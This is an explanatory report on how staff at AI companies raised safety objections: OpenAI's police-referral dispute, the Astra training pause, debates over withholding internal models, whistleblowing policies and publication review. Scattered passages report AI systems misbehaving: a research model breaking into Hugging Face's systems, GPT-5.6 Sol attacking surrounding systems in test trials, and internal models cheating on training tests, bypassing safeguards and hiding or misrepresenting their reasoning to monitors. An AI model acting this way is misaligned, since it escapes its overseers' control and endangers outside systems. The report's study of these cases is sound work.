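By November, survivors, victims' families, British Columbia and the local school district had brought 41 lawsuits against OpenAI over the shooting. The plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the shooter's account found a credible threat and recommended contacting Canadian police, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's leaders replied that the case did not meet a "higher threshold" for credible and imminent threats, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

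Thirty of the complaints, filed on 2 September, also allege that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. The plaintiffs make part of this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but cannot yet prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond (2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*) that Lehane had no part in the original decision and that the investigators report to Kwon. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon did not address whether any investigator had recommended telling the police.

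OpenAI gave its fullest explanation in a letter from its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), to Canada's AI minister. She wrote that a person had reviewed the account and that the company had not found the credible and imminent planning its rules then required. She did not mention a disagreement. It is therefore likely, but not proven, that some staff favoured a referral, and who turned them down remains in dispute. On 3 December a US judge ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, with narrow redactions, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The conversations should help outsiders judge how alarming the account looked to reviewers, but only internal records or testimony can show how OpenAI reached its decision.

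Worried reviewers had no rule to cite that required OpenAI to alert the police. Its privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with authorities to protect the public but did not oblige it to, and in November its lawyers argued that it had no duty to warn the police. The company has also argued that alerting them too readily could cause unintended harm. Some flagged users will only have been writing fiction or venting, and the case for this referral looks clearer after the shooting than it may have in June 2025.

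OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police. O'Leary wrote that the company had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement "several months ago", and that it no longer expected a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before it would make a referral. She said OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria. Some of its staff had reportedly taken that position at the time.

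Whether their objection helped bring this about depends partly on when OpenAI changed the criteria. Global News asked the company for the exact date and got no answer. O'Leary's phrase "several months ago", written 16 days after the shooting, suggests that the work began before it. In that case, the staff debate could have contributed, as could other cases of harm involving chatbots. If the decisive changes came after the shooting, the deaths and the political reaction would be enough to explain them.

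The later commitments followed more clearly from government pressure. Canadian ministers met OpenAI in February, and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that the government would make changes itself if the company did not act very quickly. O'Leary then promised a direct contact for Canadian police, at the ministers' request. She also promised better detection of banned users who return, because Van Rootselaar had opened a second account that OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. In March Altman agreed to several further steps requested by the AI minister, Evan Solomon, according to Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols*. Osman (2026) reported that Solomon also wanted OpenAI to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year, and that Solomon said Altman had told him such reassessments were already under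 way. Altman apologised to the town in April.

### The August 2026 training pause

In August 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had paused some of its training. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that this was the company's first such pause over safety concerns, and that OpenAI had determined that its upcoming Astra model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. A quick reader might conclude that OpenAI rated Astra Critical and then stopped a large training run.

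OpenAI described a different order of events in its own posts. The two-week halt followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. On 7 August, while Astra's rating was still unsettled, OpenAI paused only the internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 28 August, it restarted its largest planned run, which it had held back for longer. Four days later, it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

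Before restarting the run, OpenAI introduced new safety and security requirements for the systems it trains models on. It also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the trials, while Astra never did.

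There is little evidence that staff objections caused the pause. OpenAI attributed its caution to the break-in, Astra's early test results and rapid progress in its research. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although its September post dates the start of the two-week halt to that incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the company's safety framework.

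The main sign of staff pressure is second-hand. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Dan Shipper, who runs another company, Every, spoke of "real concern internally" among researchers. He did not name an employee who had asked for a pause or an executive who had received such a request. Forlini noticed that OpenAI's talk of "pacing" its development echoed a public letter that safety experts had signed after the break-in. OpenAI may have used the word in response to the letter, or just because it was milder than "pause".

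The tests that staff ran on Astra gave OpenAI a result it could compare with a written threshold, which the GPT-4o testers had lacked. Even so, OpenAI's pause did not cover smaller training runs or product work, and Anthropic did not pause. The company said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

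### Models that staff think are too dangerous to release

By late November the argument had shifted to unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some want to keep such models for internal use, while others think the companies should stop training new ones.

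They worry that models are becoming more capable faster than developers are learning to control them. More capable models are better at cheating on the tests they are rewarded for passing in training, sometimes by bypassing safeguards. Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal the cheating because, according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Several employees also said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and staff with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit first.

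An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. For example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, to allow for more security.

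Anthropic is right that withholding a model leaves some of the danger in place. In its September post on Astra, OpenAI wrote that a model with strong hacking skills could cause severe harm if a malicious person used it or if it took harmful actions that nobody had authorised. Keeping the model inside the company mostly prevents malicious use, except where someone steals it or an employee misuses it, but does not stop the model from taking unauthorised actions. OpenAI never meant to release the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. California's lawsuit over the break-in alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested its experimental models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI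 lab had identified.

In some ways a model is more dangerous inside the company than outside it. Staff may run it without the refusals and filters that customers get, as OpenAI did in July. It may work close to the company's own code and to the training of later models. Fewer people can also notice a fault. User feedback helped show OpenAI that something was wrong within two days of the GPT-4o launch, but a model that only employees use gets no such scrutiny.

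The employees who oppose release are therefore asking for something different from those who oppose further training. A company could withhold a model from release and keep building more capable ones in private, which would risk another escape. To stop training, it would have to give up, at least for a time, the work its position in the industry depends on.

Mills's account is good evidence that the debate is real and involves both companies. It is weaker evidence of how many employees hold each view, because her sources are anonymous and some work elsewhere. She does not identify a specific request that staff made to a specific executive. By early December, neither company had announced that it would stop releasing or training frontier models.

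### What helped an objection succeed

There is no public evidence that any of these companies did everything an objecting employee asked at the time the employee asked it. When an objection had some effect, the employee had usually found a fault that other people could check. Anyone could enter Jones's prompts and see the results, as CNBC did. The GPT-4o testers had only a feeling that something was wrong, and OpenAI gave it weight only after users had run into the same problem.

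Staff objections were also more likely to succeed when the company could fix the problem without giving up the product. Microsoft could block a few prompts in days, and OpenAI could go back to the previous GPT-4o in about a day. Employees who want an end to training are asking for much more. The people testing Astra could at least measure it against a level in OpenAI's safety framework, but these employees have no written threshold that would oblige either company to agree.

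These conclusions are tentative. They come from a few cases, and the cases that become public are not typical. Staff probably succeed more often than the public record shows, because when a tester raises a doubt and a manager quietly postpones the launch, neither has much reason to announce it. Anthropic's delay to pretraining became public through a spokesperson's reply to a critical article, and it is unclear whether staff had asked for it. OpenAI revealed its testers' doubts about GPT-4o only because the launch had failed.

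The public record also leaves out many of employees' failed objections. When a company overrules an objection and nothing goes wrong, outsiders rarely hear of it, and some of those objections will have been mistaken. Employees who lose an argument may also prefer to keep quiet, especially after OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The two sides dispute the reasons for the dismissal.

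| Case | Objection | Decision | Later outcome | Evidence that the objection mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off | OpenAI launched it | OpenAI withdrew it within days and let behaviour problems block launches | Weak for the withdrawal, strong for the new rule |
| Copilot Designer, 2023–24 | Shane Jones asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool, then went to regulators | Microsoft kept it available | Microsoft blocked some prompts | Moderate, mainly from the timing |
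| British Columbia shooting, 2025–26 | Some staff reportedly urged OpenAI's leaders to tell the police | OpenAI closed the account without telling them | OpenAI loosened its referral criteria | Uncertain, because OpenAI has not dated the change |
| Training pause, August 2026 | Second-hand reports of concern among researchers, with no specific request | OpenAI paused some training | OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August under stricter rules | Weak; OpenAI credits test results and the Hugging Face break-in |
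| Unreleased models, November 2026 | Anonymous staff at Anthropic and OpenAI oppose release or further training | Neither company has announced a halt | The debate continues | Too early to judge |

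## Reporting a concern inside the company

When Shane Jones went public about Microsoft's image generator, the company said it had recommended that he use its internal channels. Internal channels are formal routes for reporting a concern within the company, such as a hotline or a board committee. Employees can use them when a manager has dismissed their concern, and a dated report makes it harder for executives to say later that nobody warned them.

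### Who may file a report, and about what

OpenAI has published the most comprehensive reporting policy of any frontier developer, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. The current version, dated 12 January (OpenAI, 2026), lets employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company file a report. But unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency, contractors who work for another firm must first tell that firm, which may not want to upset a large customer. Covering contractors also costs the developer more because it may need extra reporting channels for them, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

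OpenAI handles misconduct and AI safety concerns separately. Misconduct means breaking a law, a regulation or a company policy, or endangering people at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI's examples include gaps in red-teaming, weak protection against known misuse and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework. The person reporting needs only a reasonable belief that the concern deserves more attention and doesn't have to show that anyone broke a law.

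The category matters because OpenAI formally investigates only misconduct. An employee with evidence that a colleague intentionally broke a safety policy can ask for an investigation, but one who thinks the policy is too weak gets a less formal review.

Anthropic's published policy is narrower. It covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. A separate, unpublished policy covers breaches of the law and of other company rules, according to Anthropic's answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The current version of the published policy dates from 24 March 2026, and Anthropic says staff can now ask informally whether something might be a breach.

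An employee who thinks the framework itself permits something dangerous has no breach to report. Since Anthropic replaced its pause commitment in February 2026, for example, training a model before its safeguards are ready no longer automatically breaks the framework. Staff can still raise such worries in a general forum for safety suggestions. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists this forum as one of three channels, along with an emergency alert system and the anonymous channel for breaches.

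### What happens to a report

OpenAI employees can report concerns anonymously through the Integrity Line, a hotline the company opened in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). They can write or speak, and the company can ask follow-up questions without learning who they are. OpenAI says it cannot access the technical data that would identify them.

The content of an anonymous report may still give the reporter away. If only six people saw a test result, only those six could have written a report about it. Employees also know that the company looks for leakers. In February 2026, according to AIWI's summary of press reports, OpenAI's security team was using a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, emails and documents to work out who could have given information to journalists. That search concerned leaks to the press, not hotline reports, but a nervous employee may not trust the company to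 treat the two differently.

The person who receives a report may answer to the executive it concerns. OpenAI's Compliance team runs the hotline and coordinates the response. AIWI welcomed this because it had criticised the previous policy for giving a large role to company lawyers, whose duty is to protect the company. But AIWI could not tell from the policy how independent Compliance is from the legal department, human resources and executives. It also found no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders.

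Under Anthropic's whistleblowing policy, as first published in December 2025, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). His duties in that role included approving training and deployment, so he could receive complaints about decisions he had approved. Reports about the officer's conduct went to Anthropic's president, who is also an executive.

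Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was writing a procedure for reports about catastrophic risks and breaches of its safety framework. Every report would go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. If an employee reported that the Chief AI Officer was rushing a launch, that officer would receive the report.

OpenAI aims to reply to a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to an investigation team, which collects documents and interviews people. The investigator then discusses the findings with human resources and others who need to know, and agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". Even a thorough investigation can achieve little if that manager wants the project to continue. OpenAI promises the reporter an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating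 circumstances.

OpenAI may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after it closes certain cases, including those about retaliation, to ask whether anyone has punished them. This could be too early, because a poor performance review or a missed promotion may come much later. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies, and none met its standard of at least 12 months of monitoring. OpenAI's definition of retaliation also excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so a reporter who gets a bad review would have to show that it was not honest.

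OpenAI's Compliance team handles AI safety concerns differently. It consults experts on the subject and asks whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. If so, it can close the matter. Otherwise it can escalate the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell the person who raised the concern when the review ends but sets no deadline.

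This review checks how OpenAI reached a decision more than whether the decision was right. In June 2025, some OpenAI staff reportedly wanted to alert the police about a user who later carried out the British Columbia shooting. If they had filed a report under today's policy, Compliance could have closed it after confirming that the responsible leaders knew about the account. AIWI notes that the policy does not specify whether the experts Compliance consults come from inside or outside the company, so they may be close colleagues of the people who made the decision.

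Compliance also largely controls whether the board hears of a concern. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that staff can report to a board member or committee, but the policy includes neither among its examples of contacts. AIWI found no right of appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for a reporter who disagrees with the outcome. If Compliance wrongly closes a case, the board may never learn of it.

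### The written policies compared

Of the six companies below, only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have published a policy specifically for reporting AI safety concerns. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come from their codes of conduct, their public statements and their answers to the Future of Life Institute. "None found" means that the institute gave the company no points, either because its policy lacks the provision or because the company has disclosed nothing about it. The institute does not grade Microsoft, so a dash marks what it did not assess, but it names Microsoft as an example of a company that is open about its whistleblowing system.

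| Company | Policy published | Anonymous reports | Ban on retaliation | Safety concerns that break no law | Contractors | Route to the board | Published statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (January 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a review but no formal investigation | Yes, some through their own employer first | If Compliance escalates the report | None |
| Anthropic (March 2026) | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes, including breaches of its safety framework | Yes | No separate channel for complaints about executives found | None |
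| Google DeepMind (survey answers, 2025) | No, only Google's code of conduct | No two-way anonymous channel found | Yes | Yes, by its own account | Yes | Separate channel for complaints about executives | None |
| Meta (survey answers, 2026) | No, only a summary in its code of conduct | Yes, in the planned procedure for AI risks | Yes | Yes, by its own account | Yes | No separate channel for complaints about executives found | None |
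| xAI (survey answers, 2025) | No | None found | Yes, by its own account | Only imminent threats to public safety, reported to government agencies | No | None found | None |
| Microsoft | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes, every year |

xAI's exclusion of contractors comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), where the company said its unpublished policy "only applies to xAI employees". This leaves out people who may see a great deal of what a model produces, such as contract workers who label its training data.

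### The campaign to publish the policies

AIWI launched its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025, with more than 35 signatories, including scholars, nonprofits and former employees of AI companies. AIWI's open call, *AI Companies*, makes two demands. At a minimum, each company should publish its whistleblowing policy, including who investigates reports, how long they have and how to appeal. It should then publish evidence that the system works, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the number of retaliation complaints and how many people who reported concerns later left the company.

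AIWI argues that employees need to know the rules before they have something to report. It interviewed current and former insiders and found that many did not know or understand their company's system for reporting concerns. One said that asking about the system felt uncomfortable. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" for using it. At least one former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on internal whistleblowing. Publishing the rules would let staff read them without anyone noticing.

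The campaign also points out that a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets and that other companies already publish theirs, including the chip-equipment maker ASML, the brewer Heineken and the bank ABN Amro. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI concedes that a published policy may be bad and that a good one may fail in practice, but outsiders need to be able to read a policy to criticise it.

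OpenAI (2024) published a three-page policy the October before the campaign began, after a public dispute over its exit contracts. In *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Transformer asked how much of it was public relations. Anthropic published its own policy in December 2025, and OpenAI released a 13-page revision in January 2026. AIWI judged that the revision at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations for the earlier version. The Information reported that an unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

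The campaign's effect is unclear. OpenAI told AIWI that it had already begun its revision when AIWI's recommendations arrived. AIWI says Anthropic was the first to publish without pressure from a regulator or a scandal, but Anthropic did so only weeks before the start of California's SB 53, which requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel. The Future of Life Institute had also called for publication. The campaign probably added to the pressure and may have improved the details of OpenAI's text.

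According to AIWI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies as of January 2026, and the institute's July index found that they still had not. Mistral, the French developer and the sixth company in the campaign, had not done so either. Anthropic also has not published its general whistleblowing policy. None of the six has met AIWI's demand for statistics, although Anthropic has promised to monitor and review its system and once gave METR some informal information about how it was used.

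### How outside groups score the policies

Stelling and colleagues included speak-up culture among the 65 criteria in their December 2025 study of safety frameworks. They looked for an established whistleblower mechanism and gave Microsoft 75%, a high mark in a study whose overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. They scored whether a framework contains a commitment, without judging its quality, and they warn that practice may differ. For example, Microsoft already had internal channels in 2023, but Jones still went to a regulator.

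The Future of Life Institute looked at the policies more closely. In July 2026 it scored nine companies from 0 to 10 on 29 points, which it took mainly from international standards for whistleblowing. It averaged the points in five groups:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection of reporters | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
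| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Oversight of the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The companies score better for accepting reports than for dealing with them. Only Meta earned any points for oversight of the reporting system, and those were for training its staff. OpenAI got 0 out of 10 for protecting reports to outside AI safety bodies and regulators, although its policy protects reports to government agencies. It got 2 for protecting people who report that the company has misled evaluators, regulators or the public, for example by misrepresenting a test in a system card.

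Small differences between these scores mean little. The institute gave Google almost the same mark as Anthropic, but relied heavily on Google's own account of a policy that outsiders cannot read. xAI's mark is low partly because it did not answer the 2026 survey, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports. The institute also gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy clearly provides for it.

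Survey answers can also describe more protection than a company's policy provides. The institute asked whether companies protect staff who go to outsiders, such as regulators or journalists, when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the answer for full protection. Its policy protects reports to public authorities but lists leaks to the media as an example of misconduct. It mentions limited protection for public disclosure only in its appendix on EU law.

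The institute also asked seven outside experts to consider how companies had treated people who spoke up. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. They were harshest about Meta, which had enforced a non-disparagement agreement that barred a former director from criticising the company. The institute knew of no publicly reported retaliation at Anthropic, which could mean that Anthropic treats critics well or that any disputes have stayed private. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns.

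### Whether employees should report internally first

Reporting internally is often the fastest way to stop something dangerous. A colleague with the right authority can halt a training run within minutes, while a regulator would first have to find out what the run was. A shared reporting channel might have brought together the warning signs that separate OpenAI teams saw before the Hugging Face break-in.

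Another advantage of reporting internally is confidentiality. An employee can attach test results and code that they might not be free to show a journalist. The details of an unpatched security flaw also stay among people who can fix it.

Colleagues may know something the reporter doesn't, for example that another team has already fixed the fault. OpenAI says it prefers staff to discuss safety concerns in ordinary meetings before using the hotline because they may need this context. A false alarm also does less damage inside the company than in a newspaper.

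Most whistleblowers seem to raise their concerns internally without being required to. AIWI reports that 75% of those who received whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2021 had first reported internally. In all six named cases that AIWI has documented at AI and technology companies, including Jones's, the employee raised the concern inside the company before going public or to the authorities.

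These cases can't show how often internal channels fail. AIWI chose them from more than 70 whistleblowing cases on the public record, and internal reports that solve the problem quietly rarely become public.

The main argument against making internal reporting compulsory is the risk of retaliation. AIWI says that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. This figure and the 75% describe different groups, because the 75% covers only people whose information earned an award. If they described the same group, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as the rest (0.95/0.75 divided by 0.05/0.25). A higher risk for them is still plausible, because an employer cannot punish someone for a report it does not know about.

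Requiring employees to report internally first would also warn the people responsible, who could then restrict access to the evidence or finish the launch while Compliance was still consulting experts. The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit that AIWI quotes, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially ones run by company lawyers. In the United States, employees who report only internally can also lose some legal protection. AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern, even internally.

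OpenAI strongly encourages staff to report concerns internally but does not require it. Staff may go to a regulator, the police or Congress at any time without telling the company. This seems better than requiring an internal report first, because employees can still use the hotline if they trust it but can avoid it if their complaint is about the person who runs it.

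## Publishing safety research: who approves it and what is held back

Safety staff can also draw attention to a danger by publishing research on it. Scientists elsewhere can then check the result, and regulators and rival companies can act on it, which they cannot do with a report to a company hotline. But the employer normally owns the research, so staff need its permission to publish. The employer decides whether they may publish, and in what form, through an internal process called publication review.

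### How a paper gets approved

Developers rarely publish their rules for approving research papers, so outsiders know them mainly from staff and leaked documents. A researcher typically shows a draft to a manager, who judges whether the science is sound and whether the company wants to discuss the subject. Lawyers check the draft for trade secrets, inventions the company may want to patent, personal data and statements that could hurt it in court. Security specialists may also read drafts that describe a dangerous ability or a way round a safeguard. Communications and policy staff may look at papers likely to interest journalists or lawmakers.

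The company can then approve the paper, ask for edits, delay it or refuse. An edit may remove one number or soften the main conclusion. A long delay can have much the same effect as a refusal, because by the time the paper appears it may describe a model that nobody uses any more. Authors who disagree can appeal to someone more senior or resign, but confidentiality terms usually continue to bind them after they leave.

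Adding reviewers lowers the chance of approval even when none of them is hostile. If five people must all approve a paper, and each independently approves nine papers in ten, 59% of papers get through (0.9⁵). Real reviewers often object to the same papers, so the loss is probably smaller. But a researcher who expects to have to persuade several reviewers may not write the paper.

### Misuse, competition and embarrassment

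Companies hold research back for three main reasons. Publishing may help someone cause harm, for example by describing an unfixed security flaw. It may also help a competitor build a better model, or make the company look bad. Most people accept the first reason, and many accept the second, at least for a business. Companies seldom give the third, so outsiders have to infer it.

| Reason | What the company needs to remove | When it could publish the rest |
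|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Details an attacker could use, such as working attack code | When someone has fixed the flaw, or the ability is common |
| Competition | Methods, costs and data that would help a rival | When rivals have caught up |
| Embarrassment | The finding itself | Possibly never |

An outsider can check a company's stated reason for withholding research against what it withheld. A company worried about misuse can usually publish its conclusions and leave out the details that would help someone cause harm. Misuse is a weaker explanation if the company also suppresses the conclusions, or still withholds a paper long after the flaw it describes has been fixed. It also helps to know whether the company withholds flattering results as readily as unflattering ones.

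Approving favourable studies more often than unfavourable ones can mislead the public even when every published paper is accurate. Suppose a company's researchers finish 100 studies, and 40 reflect badly on its products. If the company approves 90% of the favourable studies and 50% of the unfavourable ones, the public sees 54 favourable studies and 20 unfavourable ones, so the unfavourable share falls from 40% to 27%.

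These comparisons fail when a passage is sensitive for several reasons at once. For example, publishing a paper on a flaw in a rival's chatbot could help attackers, start a quarrel with the rival and lead people to ask awkward questions about the company's own chatbot. The comparisons also fail when outsiders don't know that a paper exists, as is usually the case when a company refuses to approve it for publication. Most of the disputes below became public because someone resigned, lost their job or spoke to a journalist.

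### GPT-2 and Timnit Gebru's paper

In February 2019, OpenAI described its language model GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version. It said it was withholding the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because it feared people would use it to write fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

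Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and others objected that they could not check its results. Two recent computer science graduates built and released a similar model in August, so the delay gave society only a few months to prepare. But OpenAI had announced what it was withholding and why, so critics could argue about the decision while it still mattered. It also let outside researchers study the risks during the delay. Both steps are consistent with a concern about misuse, though OpenAI may also have wanted attention.

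The 2020 dispute at Google was over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper that Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, had written with the linguist Emily Bender and others. The paper discusses the energy that large language models consume, the biased text they learn from, and the risk that readers mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google was already using such models in its search engine. In November, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of the Google employees.

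Gebru asked who had objected and on what grounds. She wrote that if Google did not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an email criticising how the company treated women and minority staff. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately because of the email to colleagues. Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her.

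Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, wrote that Gebru had resigned. He said reviewers had been given one day instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at short notice. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of their literature review.

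Missing references are normally a reason to revise a paper, so Dean's explanation does not fully account for the demand to withdraw it. Later that month Reuters reported that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics", which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff. It also reported that a manager had told researchers writing another paper to strike a positive tone. Embarrassment probably played some part in the demand. The disputed paper came out in March 2021 with Gebru among its authors, and the dispute brought it far more readers than it would otherwise have had.

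### Tighter review at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and authors often had to convince several staff members that a paper should be published (passages quoted in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). One researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers today. Google researchers described the transformer in 2017, and most current language models, including those of Google's competitors, are based on it.

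Google DeepMind's six-month wait for strategic papers is plainly about competition. But researchers said the company had also held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. It seems to have withheld the first kind to avoid embarrassment, although publishing it could also have shown rivals where Google was behind. Google DeepMind replied that it was updating its policies while preserving its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that it did not block papers on security flaws, and gave other companies time to repair a flaw before publishing.

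By August 2026, there were no public reports that Google DeepMind had loosened these rules. That month, Fortune (2026) published figures from the research firm Zeki showing that, of the staff who left Google DeepMind over 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers suggested that the tighter rules may have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions. The timing fits, but Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict what staff publish, so people who moved there may have wanted something else, such as higher pay. Google DeepMind did not respond to Fortune.

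At OpenAI, complaints about publication go back further. Miles Brundage, who led its team on readiness for advanced AI, left in October 2024 and wrote that the constraints on publishing had become too much for him. He considered some limits reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy. Fortune (2024) reported that he was not the first to have such difficulties. In 2023 Sam Altman criticised Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing a paper that compared the company's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. He was worried partly because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time.

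The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. In a parting message to colleagues, he wrote that its economic research team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become more guarded about research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Cunningham declined to comment to WIRED. He now works at METR, according to Gizmodo.

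After Cunningham resigned, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should discuss hard subjects but also "build solutions", according to Futurism's *Closed Book*. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reports OpenAI's response that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society. The chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, had held the post since at least October 2024, almost a year before Cunningham resigned, so his appointment does not answer a complaint about what happened later. No one has named a specific study that OpenAI refused to publish, so Cunningham's charge is hard to test.

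Enterprise DNA, a company that sells AI training, reports that OpenAI opened an Economic Research Exchange in 2026 to give independent researchers access to data on how people use its products. The exchange could partly answer the objection if the researchers may publish unwelcome results without OpenAI's approval.

### The chain-of-thought paper of July 2025

Staff at competing companies sometimes publish together. In July 2025 about 40 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. A chain of thought is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The first author, Tomek Korbak, then worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and later joined OpenAI. OpenAI dismissed him and a co-author in October 2026.

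"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" disclosed no company secrets. It argued that models often have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which gives people a chance to notice a plan to misbehave. But developers could easily lose this advantage. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to hide its intentions and misbehave anyway. Future designs might also reason in strings of numbers that nobody can read. The paper asked developers to measure how well a model's reasoning can be monitored, publish the results in system cards and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

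Several of these things have since happened. METR (2026) began testing how well one model can detect another model's secret second task from its actions, and how much it helps to see that model's written reasoning. OpenAI reported on monitorability in the system card for GPT-6 Astra and calls preserving it a core goal of its research. The paper probably contributed to these changes, but OpenAI's researchers had already warned in March 2025 against training models on how their reasoning looks.

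On 7 May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken its own policy by rewarding models partly on their written reasoning in some training runs. The mistake affected several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training* (2026). OpenAI found no clear sign that the mistake had made the models harder to monitor. It corrected the reward systems, extended its automatic checks and asked Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR to review its analysis.

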